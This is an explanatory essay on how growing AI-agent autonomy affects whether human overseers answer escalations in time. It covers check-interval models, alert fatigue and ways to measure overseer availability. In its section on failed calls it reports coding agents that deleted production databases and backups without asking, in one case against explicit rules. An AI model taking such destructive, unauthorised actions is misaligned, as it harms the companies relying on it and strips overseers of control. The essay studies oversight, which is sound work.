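# Why greater agent autonomy makes the overseer less available at escalation time

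## What happens when an AI agent calls for a human

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps without a person dictating each one. Its tools let it run code, send messages, place orders or change records. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle purchases, and they usually keep a person available for decisions that the agent should not make alone. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its models, found signs of a human in the loop for 73% of the actions that agents took through the company's public programming interface.

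The overseer is the person an AI agent calls for. An escalation is a call from the agent, or from software monitoring it, that hands a decision to the overseer. Autonomy here means how much an agent does between one human decision and the next.

Long before language models existed, engineers used this division of labour, in which a person sets the goals and a machine does the work, and called it supervisory control. In some plants the process runs by itself while an operator checks it occasionally and adjusts it. Other machines carry out an instruction, report the result and wait for the next one. A coding agent combines the two patterns. It takes an instruction and reports at the end, but its user can also check on it and redirect it partway through. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes the same shift for computing in general: nobody can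 issue commands one by one to a program that pursues a goal for hours or days, so the human role moves from commanding to supervising, and human attention becomes the scarce resource.

### One call in the night

Suppose a developer at a small booking company asks an agent to move the customer records to a new database overnight. The company has told its customers that the site will reopen at six in the morning. The developer starts the job at ten and goes to bed. By three the agent has copied the records and must delete the old database before the site can reopen. But the old database holds forty more records than the new one, so the agent stops, messages the developer's phone and waits.

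A simple rule would produce this call. The technical guide *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent escalate if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. Deleting a database is irreversible, so the agent would escalate however confident it was. The surrounding software can also respond without waking anyone. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists pausing, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the action, deferring it and rolling it back alongside escalation.

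Most calls are less serious than this one. When Anthropic sorted the reasons its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work, the most common, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 11% of stops were to request approval or confirmation before an action. An overseer therefore gets a serious question among many ordinary ones, or after a long period without any.

The developer's response time includes noticing the alert, reaching a screen, working out what has happened, deciding what to do, and acting. The invented figures below compare her response that night with her response during a run she follows from her desk.

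| Part of the response | What it involves here | Asleep at home | At her desk, following the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Seeing the message | 130 min | 1 min |
| Reaching a screen | Finding the laptop, logging in | 10 min | 0 min |
| Rebuilding the picture | Reading the log, tracing the forty records | 25 min | 5 min |
| Deciding | Weighing deletion against a late opening | 5 min | 5 min |
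| Acting | Sending the answer, letting the agent carry it out | 5 min | 5 min |
| Total | | 175 min | 16 min |

She makes it with five minutes to spare. The two columns differ only in the first three parts. Deciding and acting take as long at night as by day, so a study that measures only how fast people decide once they are at the right screen would miss nearly all of the delay.

The time budget is how long the overseer has to answer an escalation before the answer comes too late to help, in this case three hours. Budgets vary enormously. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which proposes a design for building legal obligations into agent software, describes a purchasing agent that must hold any order of €50,000 or more until a manager rules on it. If the manager doesn't rule within 600 seconds, the software refuses the order. That refusal is a default action, which is what the agent does if the time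 budget runs out without an answer. The developer's agent might leave the old database alone and keep the site closed, which is safe but prolongs the closure.

Two probabilities describe how well the arrangement works. Availability is the probability that an overseer answers an escalation within its time budget. If *T* is the sum of the five parts and *B* is the budget, availability is the probability that *T* ≤ *B*. Readiness is the probability that an overseer who has answered in time decides correctly. The chance that a call gets a timely and correct answer is then

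availability × readiness.

If availability is 0.9 and readiness is 0.8, their product is 0.72, so 28% of calls go wrong even though each value seems high on its own.

Researchers have long treated these two quantities separately. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) models each possible decision-maker with one function for the probability of a response by a given time and another for the expected quality of the decision. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) mathematically models several agents that share one person and assumes every answer is correct, which leaves only the timing to study. In practice, an overseer can trade one quantity for the other. The developer could have tapped "yes" as soon as she saw the message, without reading the log. That would have raised her availability, but the company might have lost forty bookings.

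### Three ways a call fails

Sometimes an agent doesn't call for a human at all. In April 2026 a coding agent, the tool Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a maker of software for car rental firms, and then the backups. According to the founder, whose account Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, the agent didn't ask for confirmation, although its rules forbade destructive commands without the user's approval. The outage lasted more than thirty hours, and the company later recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reported a similar case in which an agent from the software platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the running system. An overseer can't respond to a request the agent never makes, and because the PocketOS deletion took nine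 seconds, even a person watching the screen would have had little chance to step in. Better staffing can't fix this failure, so the fix has to be in the agent or the software around it.

An agent may also call for a human and get the answer too late. Scerri and colleagues saw this in Electric Elves, a system that gave each member of a research group a software assistant named Friday to reschedule meetings and handle similar chores. At first, Friday waited indefinitely after passing a decision to its user, while colleagues stood waiting at the meeting room. The researchers then had Friday act by itself after five minutes, which ended the indefinite waiting but led one Friday to wrongly cancel the group's weekly meeting. Scerri and colleagues also note that after sending an email, the software may be unable to tell whether the person has read it, or even whether the person knows that the decision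 is theirs. Any agent that runs overnight has the same difficulty.

Human help can also come late because the system asks for it late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that human workers could on average make up for the agent's technical limits, though this took extra time. They helped much less once the customer's mood had soured. Workers who stepped in before the software called them could resolve the problem and partly repair the customer's mood. Evidently, some of the time available for effective help had passed before the escalation rule was triggered.

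The remaining failure is a prompt but wrong answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers approved or refused an agent's commands one at a time. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one routine request with a plainly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. By the definitions above, the testers' availability was close to perfect, but their readiness was very poor. They were not guarding their own code, and Anthropic published the result in support of a product change, so the exact figure may not carry over to people with something to lose. Still, the decline over a session suggests that a quick reply should not be treated as evidence of oversight.

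### Approving, monitoring and being on call

An overseer can stand in three different relations to an agent, and the word "oversight" covers all of them.

When a person is in the loop, the agent cannot act without their approval, so every action is an escalation. Claude Code originally worked this way by default, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 97% of the requests. Most were presumably harmless, but the test with the dangerous command suggests that users accepted some out of habit.

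Under monitoring, the agent acts without asking permission while a person watches and interrupts. The overseer is responsible for spotting trouble and, according to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), must be able to find unwanted behaviour and react to it effectively. Claude Code users tend to move towards this arrangement as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) to around 9%. Experienced users therefore kept paying attention as they gave up approval, at least in interactive sessions, where the user has reason to be nearby.

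A person on call does something else, or sleeps, and relies on the agent or its monitoring software to raise the alarm. In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. The check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. Anthropic says one company, Nuro, runs research agents overnight in this mode and reviews their work in the morning. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to running systems themselves.

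An on-call arrangement can look just like monitoring on paper, since both give the overseer a stop button and a place in the organisation chart. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. They make a related point about time horizons, a popular measure of AI ability based on how long a task would take a human. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. A horizon of several hours indicates how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it can safely run unattended.

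### The claim and the counterclaim

The claim is that as escalations become rarer, each one is less likely to reach an overseer who is present and ready. Specifically, if the escalation rate (the number of escalations per hour of operation) falls while the task and time budget stay fixed, the claim predicts that the product of availability and readiness will also fall.

The claim that greater autonomy makes the overseer less available is about each call, so it can be true even if the total number of failures falls. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls a month and 90% get a timely and correct answer, which leaves ten failures. A better agent makes ten calls and only 60% succeed, which leaves four. Whether the company is safer depends on which calls remain. An agent that has learned to settle the easy questions will probably still refer the hard ones to its overseer, and four mishandled deletions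 can do more damage than ten mishandled questions about formatting.

More autonomy also doesn't always mean fewer calls. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Anthropic also found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If people give a better agent harder work, it may call on them as often as before.

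Where calls do become rarer, the overseer could become less available in three ways. One is by turning to other work. Someone whom an agent interrupts every ten minutes stays close to the screen, but after hours without a call, they start another task and check on the agent less often, so the agent waits longer for an answer.

Greater autonomy can also make an overseer less available when the employer sees the overseer idle and assigns more agents. The number of agents assigned to one overseer is the span. If an agent that used to call six times an hour now calls once, the employer can raise the span from one to six and keep the overseer as busy as before, but each call may now concern any of six tasks. Calls can also overlap. Wang and colleagues illustrate their model with two coding agents that have both paused for the same person, one to ask which time zone defines a business day and the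 other to ask whether a customer may combine two discounts.

An overseer's knowledge of the task can also fade, even if they stay at their desk. Researchers describe people as "out of the loop" when they have stopped following an automated process and must work out what it is doing before they can act. This lowers the overseer's readiness, and it can also lower their availability because catching up takes time.

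An obvious counterclaim is that fewer calls leave an overseer freer to answer. Besanson treats escalations as a queue in front of a fixed number of operators. The expected wait in such a queue rises more and more steeply as calls approach the operators' capacity, so cutting the calls shortens the wait. The testers who approved dangerous commands also grew less careful as the requests piled up, so fewer requests might have kept them more alert.

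Both sides can be right, because they hold different things constant. Besanson's operators are at their posts whether or not anyone calls. Wang and colleagues give their overseer a fixed probability of being available in each period, however often the agents ask. The claim is that this probability changes when the agents ask less. For a night operator paid to sit at a console, fewer calls mean a shorter queue, and the only open question is how well the operator still knows the work. The developer in the example has no such post, and she went to bed because the agent hardly ever calls.

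## How fewer interruptions lengthen the wait for an answer

During the working day, an overseer is often busy with something else. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, observe that people waiting for an agent tend either to switch to other activities, which can fragment their attention, or to stay and watch while wondering whether they are wasting their time. The developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents in real time, and some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as an abnormally long run. But an agent that has stopped to ask a question can look just like one on a long run, so a developer who relies on this sign finds the question late. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), using records of 35,037 coding sessions, found that the median session was active for only 20%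 of its lifetime, which leaves plenty of time for such delays.

### How often to check

Suppose the developer at the booking company has an agent running in a background window while she does her own work. The agent makes no sound when it needs a decision, so she finds out only by checking. Each check takes her *c* minutes, including the time to find her place again. Calls for a decision arrive at random, at an average rate of *L* per minute. Each minute that a call waits is as bad as losing *d* minutes of her work, so if *d* = 0.5, two minutes of waiting are as bad as one lost minute.

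If she checks every *T* minutes, checking costs her *c*/*T* per minute. A call is equally likely to arrive at any point between two checks, so on average it waits half the interval, *T*/2. (Maintenance engineers use the same approximation for the time a broken machine goes unnoticed, as the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* explains.) Waiting therefore costs *L*·*d*·*T*/2 per minute, and the two costs together come to

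*c*/*T* + *L*·*d*·*T*/2.

Longer intervals make checking cheaper and waiting dearer. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which happens at

*T* = √(2*c*/(*L*·*d*)).

The costs in this illustration are invented, but the trade-off is old. Kaio and Osaki's *Inspection policies* (1988) compares ways of scheduling inspections for a machine whose failures show up only on inspection. Their model has one cost for each inspection and another for each unit of time that a failure goes unnoticed. If the machine is equally likely to fail at any moment, their own scheduling method gives the same square root.

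The table compares an agent that calls twelve times an hour with one that calls once in eight hours, assuming that a check takes one minute and *d* is 0.5.

| | 12 calls an hour | One call in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between checks | 4.5 min | 44 min |
| Mean wait per call | 2.2 min | 22 min |
| Checks in eight hours | 107 | 11 |
| Total waiting in eight hours | 215 min | 22 min |
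| Calls she sees within 10 minutes | 100% | 23% |

Calls are now 96 times rarer, and each takes about ten times longer to be answered, because the wait grows with the square root of the time between calls. Total waiting has still fallen by nine-tenths, and the developer has regained about an hour and a half of her day, so her choice to check less often is reasonable.

The last row shows how a longer wait can do harm. If a call is useless unless she sees it within ten minutes, checking every 4.5 minutes catches every call, but checking every 44 minutes catches only 10/44 of them. Her availability drops from 1 to 0.23 even though she hasn't been careless, and it would be lower if she needed some of the ten minutes to work out an answer. If she had an hour to notice each call, both schedules would catch every call. A longer wait does harm only when it exceeds the time limit or when each minute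 of delay causes serious losses.

Real waits will often be longer than those in the table, which are for an overseer who checks at perfectly regular intervals and spots every waiting call. If she checks at random moments, with the same average gap of 44 minutes, the mean wait doubles to 44 minutes, because a call is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. She may also miss a call when she checks, as in the inspections Kaio and Osaki analyse, which can miss a failure. If she has a 50% chance of missing a waiting call at each check, she should check every 25 minutes, and even then the mean wait rises to 38 minutes.

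She would also have little reason to notice if her checks became too rare. Doubling the interval from 44 minutes to 88 doubles the wait but raises the total time lost by only a quarter, from about 22 minutes a day to 27. Kaio and Osaki similarly found that total costs differed by no more than half a percent between schedules that put the first inspection anywhere from 114 to 131 time units after the start.

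Another simplification is that every check takes the same amount of time. A check that involves reading everything the agent has done so far takes longer as the work grows. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) proves that, in this case, the best schedule for a fixed number of reviews puts them relatively close together early on, with later gaps never shorter than earlier ones. The reviews in that model are meant to improve the work, not to notice calls from the agent. But an overseer who relies on such a schedule to notice calls will be slowest to answer near the end of a run, when the booking company's agent wanted to delete the old database.

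### How people choose when to look

Researchers studied how often a supervisor should look at a machine long before anyone supervised a coding agent. Much of their work goes back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) adapts his account of supervisory control to coding agents. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, explains a rule that Sheridan proposed in 1970. What a supervisor learns from a look is useful for a while and then goes out of date. Each look also has a cost, which is lower per minute the longer the supervisor waits before the next one. The best time to look again is when the remaining value of the last look exceeds this cost per minute by the largest amount.

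Moray extends the rule to a supervisor with several instruments to watch, who also has to weigh the chance of missing something on one while looking at another. An overseer's other work can count as another instrument. When she has an urgent deadline, a glance at the agent takes a minute and also puts the deadline at risk, so she will check less often even if the agent calls as much as before.

People may not follow such rules in practice. In the 1960s John Senders had groups of five students watch panels of dials and press a switch whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The pointers differed in bandwidth, the highest frequency in a signal, so a low-bandwidth pointer moved slowly and crossed its limit less often. According to a theorem from signal processing, an observer must sample a signal at a rate of at least twice its bandwidth to reconstruct it. With four dials, the students glanced more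 often at pointers with higher bandwidth, roughly as the theorem predicts. With six dials, they still looked more at the faster pointers, but the differences were much smaller.

In *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, with results that closely resembled the originals. They summarise Senders's data with a straight line in which glances per second equal 0.18 plus 0.61 times the bandwidth. By that line, the fastest dial received only 2.4 times as many glances as the slowest, despite having sixteen times the bandwidth. The slowest dial received about three times as many glances as the theorem requires, and the fastest about half as many.

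Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, found a similar reluctance to look away for long in participants who had to predict a changing signal and were penalized for each sample. They tended to avoid long intervals between samples, even when those were best. An overseer with the same habit would check a quiet agent more often than every 44 minutes, so the wait would grow less than tenfold.

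But even the slowest dial in these experiments moved through a cycle in about 33 seconds, and the participants had nothing to do but watch the dials. A call that comes once in eight hours is hundreds of times rarer. For very rare events, Moray expected the opposite error, arguing that people may treat a low probability as zero and stop looking at that source altogether. One reason, from learning theory, is that a habit of looking tends to die out if it never turns up anything. In the check-in model, this amounts to setting *L* to zero, which makes the best interval infinite. The overseer then finds the call only when something else brings her back.

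Moray was reasoning from theory here, and he called for research on how to train operators for very rare events. At least one result points the other way. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. The best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. People with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, but they improved over time, which one would not expect if they were losing the habit of checking it.

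### When the rare call is the serious one

So far, a minute's delay has been treated as equally harmful whether calls are rare or frequent. That is unlikely if the remaining calls are the hard ones. In that case *d* rises as *L* falls, and the best interval depends only on their product. If calls become 96 times rarer and delay on each becomes 96 times as harmful, *d* goes from 0.5 to 48 and the best interval stays at 4.5 minutes. The developer should then check 107 times a day to catch one call. If delay becomes only ten times as harmful, she should check about every 14 minutes.

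Suppose she goes by the frequency of calls anyway and checks every 44 minutes. In the case where *d* is 48, the single call waits 22 minutes on average, and the day's checking and waiting together amount to a loss of about 1,060 minutes of her time. Checking every 4.5 minutes would have reduced the loss to 215. Her loss is about five times as large because she set her schedule by how often calls come instead of by how much they matter. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating human attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when an action affects people other than the one who delegated it.

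Overseers are likely to get this wrong, partly because they experience how often an agent calls every day but may learn how much a call matters only when one goes badly. A dispute about pilots illustrates how hard it is to separate frequency from importance. Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded where forty pilots looked while landing and took the number of glances at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Moray later suggested that the pilots might have looked at some instruments more often only because their pointers moved faster. Eisma and colleagues point out that nobody could settle the matter because the original study did not record the pointers' movements.

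But people can take importance into account. In experiments by Michael Fleetwood that Eisma and colleagues review, the number of points participants could earn from a dial affected how long they looked at it. A widely supported model of visual attention includes an event's value as well as its expected frequency. Participants in an experiment can see what each dial is worth, but an overseer whose checks have found nothing for weeks has no similar measure of what a check is worth.

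Another reason is that the overseer often bears little of the cost of a late answer. If each minute of delay costs the booking company *d* but the developer feels only a quarter of that, her best interval is twice as long as the company's. If she feels a hundredth, it is ten times as long. She could therefore be away too much even if she estimated the rate and seriousness of calls perfectly.

An overseer may also judge a troubled run by the record of healthy ones. *Cadence* (2026) tested an automated monitor that checked a coding agent at fixed intervals and gave it guidance. The 300 software tasks were split by whether the agent had solved them without a monitor. Of the 155 tasks it had failed, the agent solved 23.87% when checked every three steps and 14.19% when checked every fifteen. On the 145 it had already solved, its success rate stayed at 88.28% or above at every interval tested.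 Because software did the checking, the results are not direct evidence about human attention, but they show why a schedule that suits most runs can be wrong for the ones that need help. An overseer can't sort runs this way in advance, because the grouping depends on already knowing which tasks the agent solved without a monitor.

The developer can adjust when she checks as she goes. In the dial experiment by Eisma and colleagues, a pointer's position and speed affected how likely participants were to look at its dial, so they were not following a fixed schedule. Similarly, a developer who sees that the agent is about to reach the deletion step can check again sooner. If she can't estimate well how often calls will come, she can choose a schedule that limits her worst possible loss. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* derives one for inspectors who don't know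 the probability of failure.

### What an alert changes

Many agents can send a notification, so the developer doesn't need to check on them. The wait is then the time she takes to notice the alert and reach a screen. At least at first, this doesn't depend on how often the agent calls. If an alert reaches her at her desk in one minute when the agent calls twelve times an hour, it will also reach her there in one minute when the agent calls once a day.

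The overseer may no longer be at her desk when an alert arrives. Having alerts makes it easier for her to leave, and she is more tempted to do so when the agent rarely interrupts her. In the overnight example, the phone did send a message, but she was asleep.

Alerts also matter more to human attention than the early dial experiments suggested. *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) repeated the task with 33 people and, in half of the trials, hid everything except the area around where the person was looking. Without peripheral vision, participants no longer distributed their attention effectively across the dials. Much of their apparent learning about which dial was busy had probably come from seeing movement at the edge of their vision. An agent in a background window offers no such cue, so an overseer who has to remember to check it is worse off than someone facing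 a panel of dials.

Even a good alert can lengthen the worst waits. Suppose notifications reach the developer nine times out of ten, each within two minutes, and she relies on checking to catch the rest. With one call every eight hours, she has only one missed alert to find every eighty hours, so the best interval between checks grows from 44 minutes to 139. The mean wait over all calls drops from 22 minutes to about 9. But when an alert fails, she now takes 69 minutes on average to answer the call, three times as long as before. Moray proposed a safeguard that could help, in which the computer logs what the operator has looked at and prompts them about anything they have neglected.

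An alert that reaches the overseer may still get no useful response. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a count of 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day in intensive care, or about forty an hour. It also cites another study in which only 16.9% of alarms correctly identified a change in the patient or a fault in a machine. According to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, about 70% of alarms in adult intensive care add nothing of value to the nurses' work.

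Nurses respond poorly to many of these alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* classed 57.65% of responses as ineffective because nurses silenced the alarm, answered late, ignored it or switched it off without investigating. Giving the nurses a manual raised the share of effective responses only from 38.9% to 46.93%. A smartwatch that helped nurses sort their alarms made more difference in *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*. It cut the median response time to alarms that needed action from 8.12 minutes to 3.27, and the longest from 63 minutes to 26. Without the watch, nurses responded more slowly to these alarms than to those that needed no action, for which the median was 3.62 minutes.

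These wards have far too many alarms, so we can't learn from their record how people respond to alarms that are rare and usually right. The record does show that the effect of fewer calls depends on which calls an agent stops making. Removing pointless calls makes the remaining ones more believable, so the overseer may respond faster. But rare calls can also be false. If an agent calls once a day and only one call in six deserves attention, its overseer meets a real problem about once every six days and gets practice at dismissing calls on the five days in between.

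### Where the effect disappears

An overseer with no other duties loses nothing by looking at the agent, so in the model *c* and the best interval are both close to zero, however rare the calls are. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, supports this exception: it found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. The exception lasts only while the employer is willing to pay someone to wait, since an idle overseer is an obvious candidate for a larger span.

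An employer can also stop overseers from going farther from their screens when the agent rarely calls. A technician who has to stay within five minutes of a screen and carry a pager that reliably wakes them will take about as long to respond to a monthly call as to an hourly one.

The effect also disappears if the overseer knows when a call will come, because all the waiting in the model comes from calls arriving at random. Many agents reach their serious decisions at predictable points, and some users would like to check in then. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents and found that 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, while only 2 wanted them solely when something risky or unexpected occurred. The booking company's agent was always going to reach the deletion step after copying the records, so the developer could have estimated the time, set an alarm for three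 o'clock and gone to bed at ten as before.

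## How to measure whether the overseer is there

In the check-in model, a developer who looks at her agent every 44 minutes sees 23% of its calls for help within ten minutes. To find the real figure, her employer needs someone to time how long she takes to see each call, because a staff rota doesn't record this.

For each escalation, the software should store when the agent called, how long the time budget was, when the overseer first responded, and when the answer took effect. Every entry needs the budget because it varies by type of call.

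The software should record separate times for the overseer's first response and her answer. On the night of the database move, the developer noticed the message after 130 minutes, and her answer took effect after 175. The first time shows when she was back, but whether the call succeeded depends on the second. If the software stops the clock when someone taps "seen", it will count a call as answered even when the budget runs out while the overseer is still reading the log.

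### Why an average wait misleads

*TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, reports timings from 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The developer's next message took a mean of 46.7 minutes to arrive, but the median was 1.4 minutes and 90% of waits were shorter than 20.6 minutes. The mean is so high because a few people left a session open and came back much later; 1% of waits lasted more than 13.9 hours. The mean alone therefore greatly overstates how long these developers usually took to reply.

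What a company needs is the share of waits that end within the budget. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, describe waits for a user's next prompt with a survival curve *S*(*t*), the probability that a wait lasts longer than *t*. If the waits are responses to escalations, availability for a budget *B* is

1 − *S*(*B*).

The curve also gives a forecast for a call that is still open. If the call has already waited for a time *t*₀, the chance that it will last beyond *t* is *S*(*t*)/*S*(*t*₀). The longer an overseer stays silent, the more likely it is that she has left. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, now covers 52 users, and in this larger pool 10% of waits last longer than about 15 minutes and 1% longer than about 11 hours. So a wait that has reached 15 minutes has a one-in-ten chance of lasting beyond 11 hours, compared with one in a hundred at the start.

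Some calls never get an answer. The agent takes its default action, or somebody closes the session, and the log contains no response time. Suppose the booking company's agents made forty calls last month, each with a budget of thirty minutes.

| | Weekdays, 9 to 6 | Weekday evenings and nights | Weekends | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 30 | 6 | 4 | 40 |
| Answered in time | 29 | 2 | 1 | 32 |
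| Answered late | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Abandoned | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Share answered in time | 97% | 33% | 25% | 80% |

A report based only on response times would leave out the three abandoned calls and give availability as 32 out of 37, or 86%. The correct figure is 32 out of 40, or 80%, but this averages two very different rates. The overseers almost always answer in time during office hours, but outside them they answer only three calls in ten in time. If the company moved more jobs to the night, so that half of the forty calls came out of hours, availability would fall to about 63%, even if the response rate in each period stayed the same.

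Agents' work also varies by time of day and day of the week. Liu and colleagues studied 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions in the United States from one week in June 2026. They found that daytime activity reached four to five times its baseline and that activity dropped at night and at weekends. There were fewer weekend sessions, but the agents did more between prompts. A company with the same pattern would have few weekend calls to learn from, even though its agents were working more autonomously then.

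### Unannounced test calls

Ten calls outside office hours are too few for a precise estimate. With three answered in time, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. More calls would narrow the range, but a more autonomous agent calls less often. An agent that calls twelve times an hour makes twenty calls in under two hours, while one that calls once every eight hours takes twenty working days.

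A company can get evidence sooner by sending test calls, which are escalations it makes up to see whether anyone answers. These measure availability only if the overseer can't tell them from real calls until she has replied. They should come through the same app, with the same sound and a believable question, and wait as long for an answer as a real call would. The company can pick the times at random from all the hours in which agents run. Overseers should know that it sends test calls, but not when. The question can be easy, because testing judgment with planted cases is a separate exercise.

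Suppose the overseer answers twenty test calls out of twenty in time. If she misses each call with probability *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.14. The company can therefore be 95% confident only that she misses fewer than about 14% of calls. An overseer who misses one call in ten would still answer all twenty in time about 12% of the time.

For *n* calls with no misses, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. A single miss makes the test considerably longer:

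| To show that the failure rate is below | Calls needed with no misses | Calls needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

At one test call each working day, 59 calls take about twelve weeks and 299 take more than a year, by which time the agent and the staff may both have changed. So in practice a company can hardly verify that a particular person answers 99% of calls. It can combine results from several overseers who work under the same arrangement, but a good overall score could hide one person who seldom answers.

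The calculation is also valid only if each call is a separate trial with the same chance of failure. Twenty calls in one evening are closer to a single trial, because an overseer who has gone to the cinema will miss them all. Daytime calls also can't substitute for night calls. If five of the twenty came at night and the overseer answered all five, the upper limit on the chance of failure at night is still 45%. It makes sense to send more of the tests at the hours when the company has most reason to doubt that anyone will answer.

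Testing can also change the overseer's behaviour. Suppose an agent that calls once in eight hours also makes one test call in that period, and the developer treats both calls as equally important. In the check-in model, her best interval between checks falls from 44 minutes to 31. The tests have made her more available, but the company can't assume that the improvement will last after they stop. Half of her calls are now false, and if the company sends many more test calls, she may start to dismiss calls the way the intensive care nurses dismissed alarms.

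### Signs that an overseer is drifting away

Between tests, the company can track how long real calls wait for an answer. If alerts bring the overseer to the screen, most waits will cluster around a typical value, perhaps two minutes. If she finds calls only when she checks the screen, the waits will be spread evenly between zero and the length of her checking interval, and she will answer calls that arrived at different times in one sitting. A change from the first pattern to the second suggests she has stopped receiving the alerts or stopped reacting to them.

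Another sign is a 90th percentile response time that rises while the median barely changes. The overseer still answers quickly when she is at her desk, but she is there less often. The median may barely move until she is away for almost half of the calls.

Recent waits also help predict the next one. Liu and colleagues trained a model on 150,000 Copilot sessions to estimate, at the end of each turn, how long the user would take to send another prompt. The average wait so far in the session and the number of turns already taken accounted for more than half of the model's predictive weight. The amount of text the agent had processed contributed little.

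Given one wait of more than a minute and one shorter wait, the model ranked them correctly 73% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, and a rule based only on the previous wait got 58%. Thirty seconds after the turn ended, the model's accuracy was at least 80%, but after half an hour it had fallen to between 25% and 43%. A company could use such a model to notice that an overseer is slowing down, but not to predict accurately how long she will be gone.

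The share of escalations answered in time can rise, even to 100%, simply because the overseer has switched off approval prompts and the agent no longer makes those requests. A company should therefore also track the escalation rate and investigate any sudden drop. It should be equally suspicious of very fast answers, since the paid testers who approved dangerous commands also answered promptly.

### What usage records show

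Many users switch off permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. Some 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a standing rule to allow certain shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed almost any command.

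In a February 2026 study, Anthropic measured how long the agent works between contacts with its user. The median stretch, or turn, lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Because it rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed as well as better models. It fell somewhat from mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

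A user therefore has little time to leave during an ordinary turn, but has the opportunity during a rare long one. A developer who starts fifty turns a day would encounter a one-in-a-thousand long turn about once every twenty working days, too seldom to develop a routine for it.

Other results in the February study suggest that humans made fewer decisions. Automatic approval rose with experience, and Anthropic's staff intervened fewer times per session. The staff figure isn't an escalation rate, because it isn't measured per hour. If sessions grew longer over the same months, the hourly rate fell even faster. In public API traffic, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these as upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a human when they didn't.

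The contrast looks sharper in Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which analysed Claude Code records from the company's customers and rated supervision as low when a human was active for 30% of a turn or less. By that measure, supervision was low in 83% of the longest turns (the top 0.1%) but in only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. Much of this difference arises because the measure is a share of the turn's length. Thirty seconds of attention is half of a one-minute turn but less than 1% of a ninety-minute one. Some long turns also contained little work, including one in which an agent spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and test process.

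An overseer who approves less may still be present. The experienced users who approved less also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, and people can seldom interrupt work they aren't following. According to Anthropic, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask more often than people stopped it, so autonomous agents still sought human input on the hardest work.

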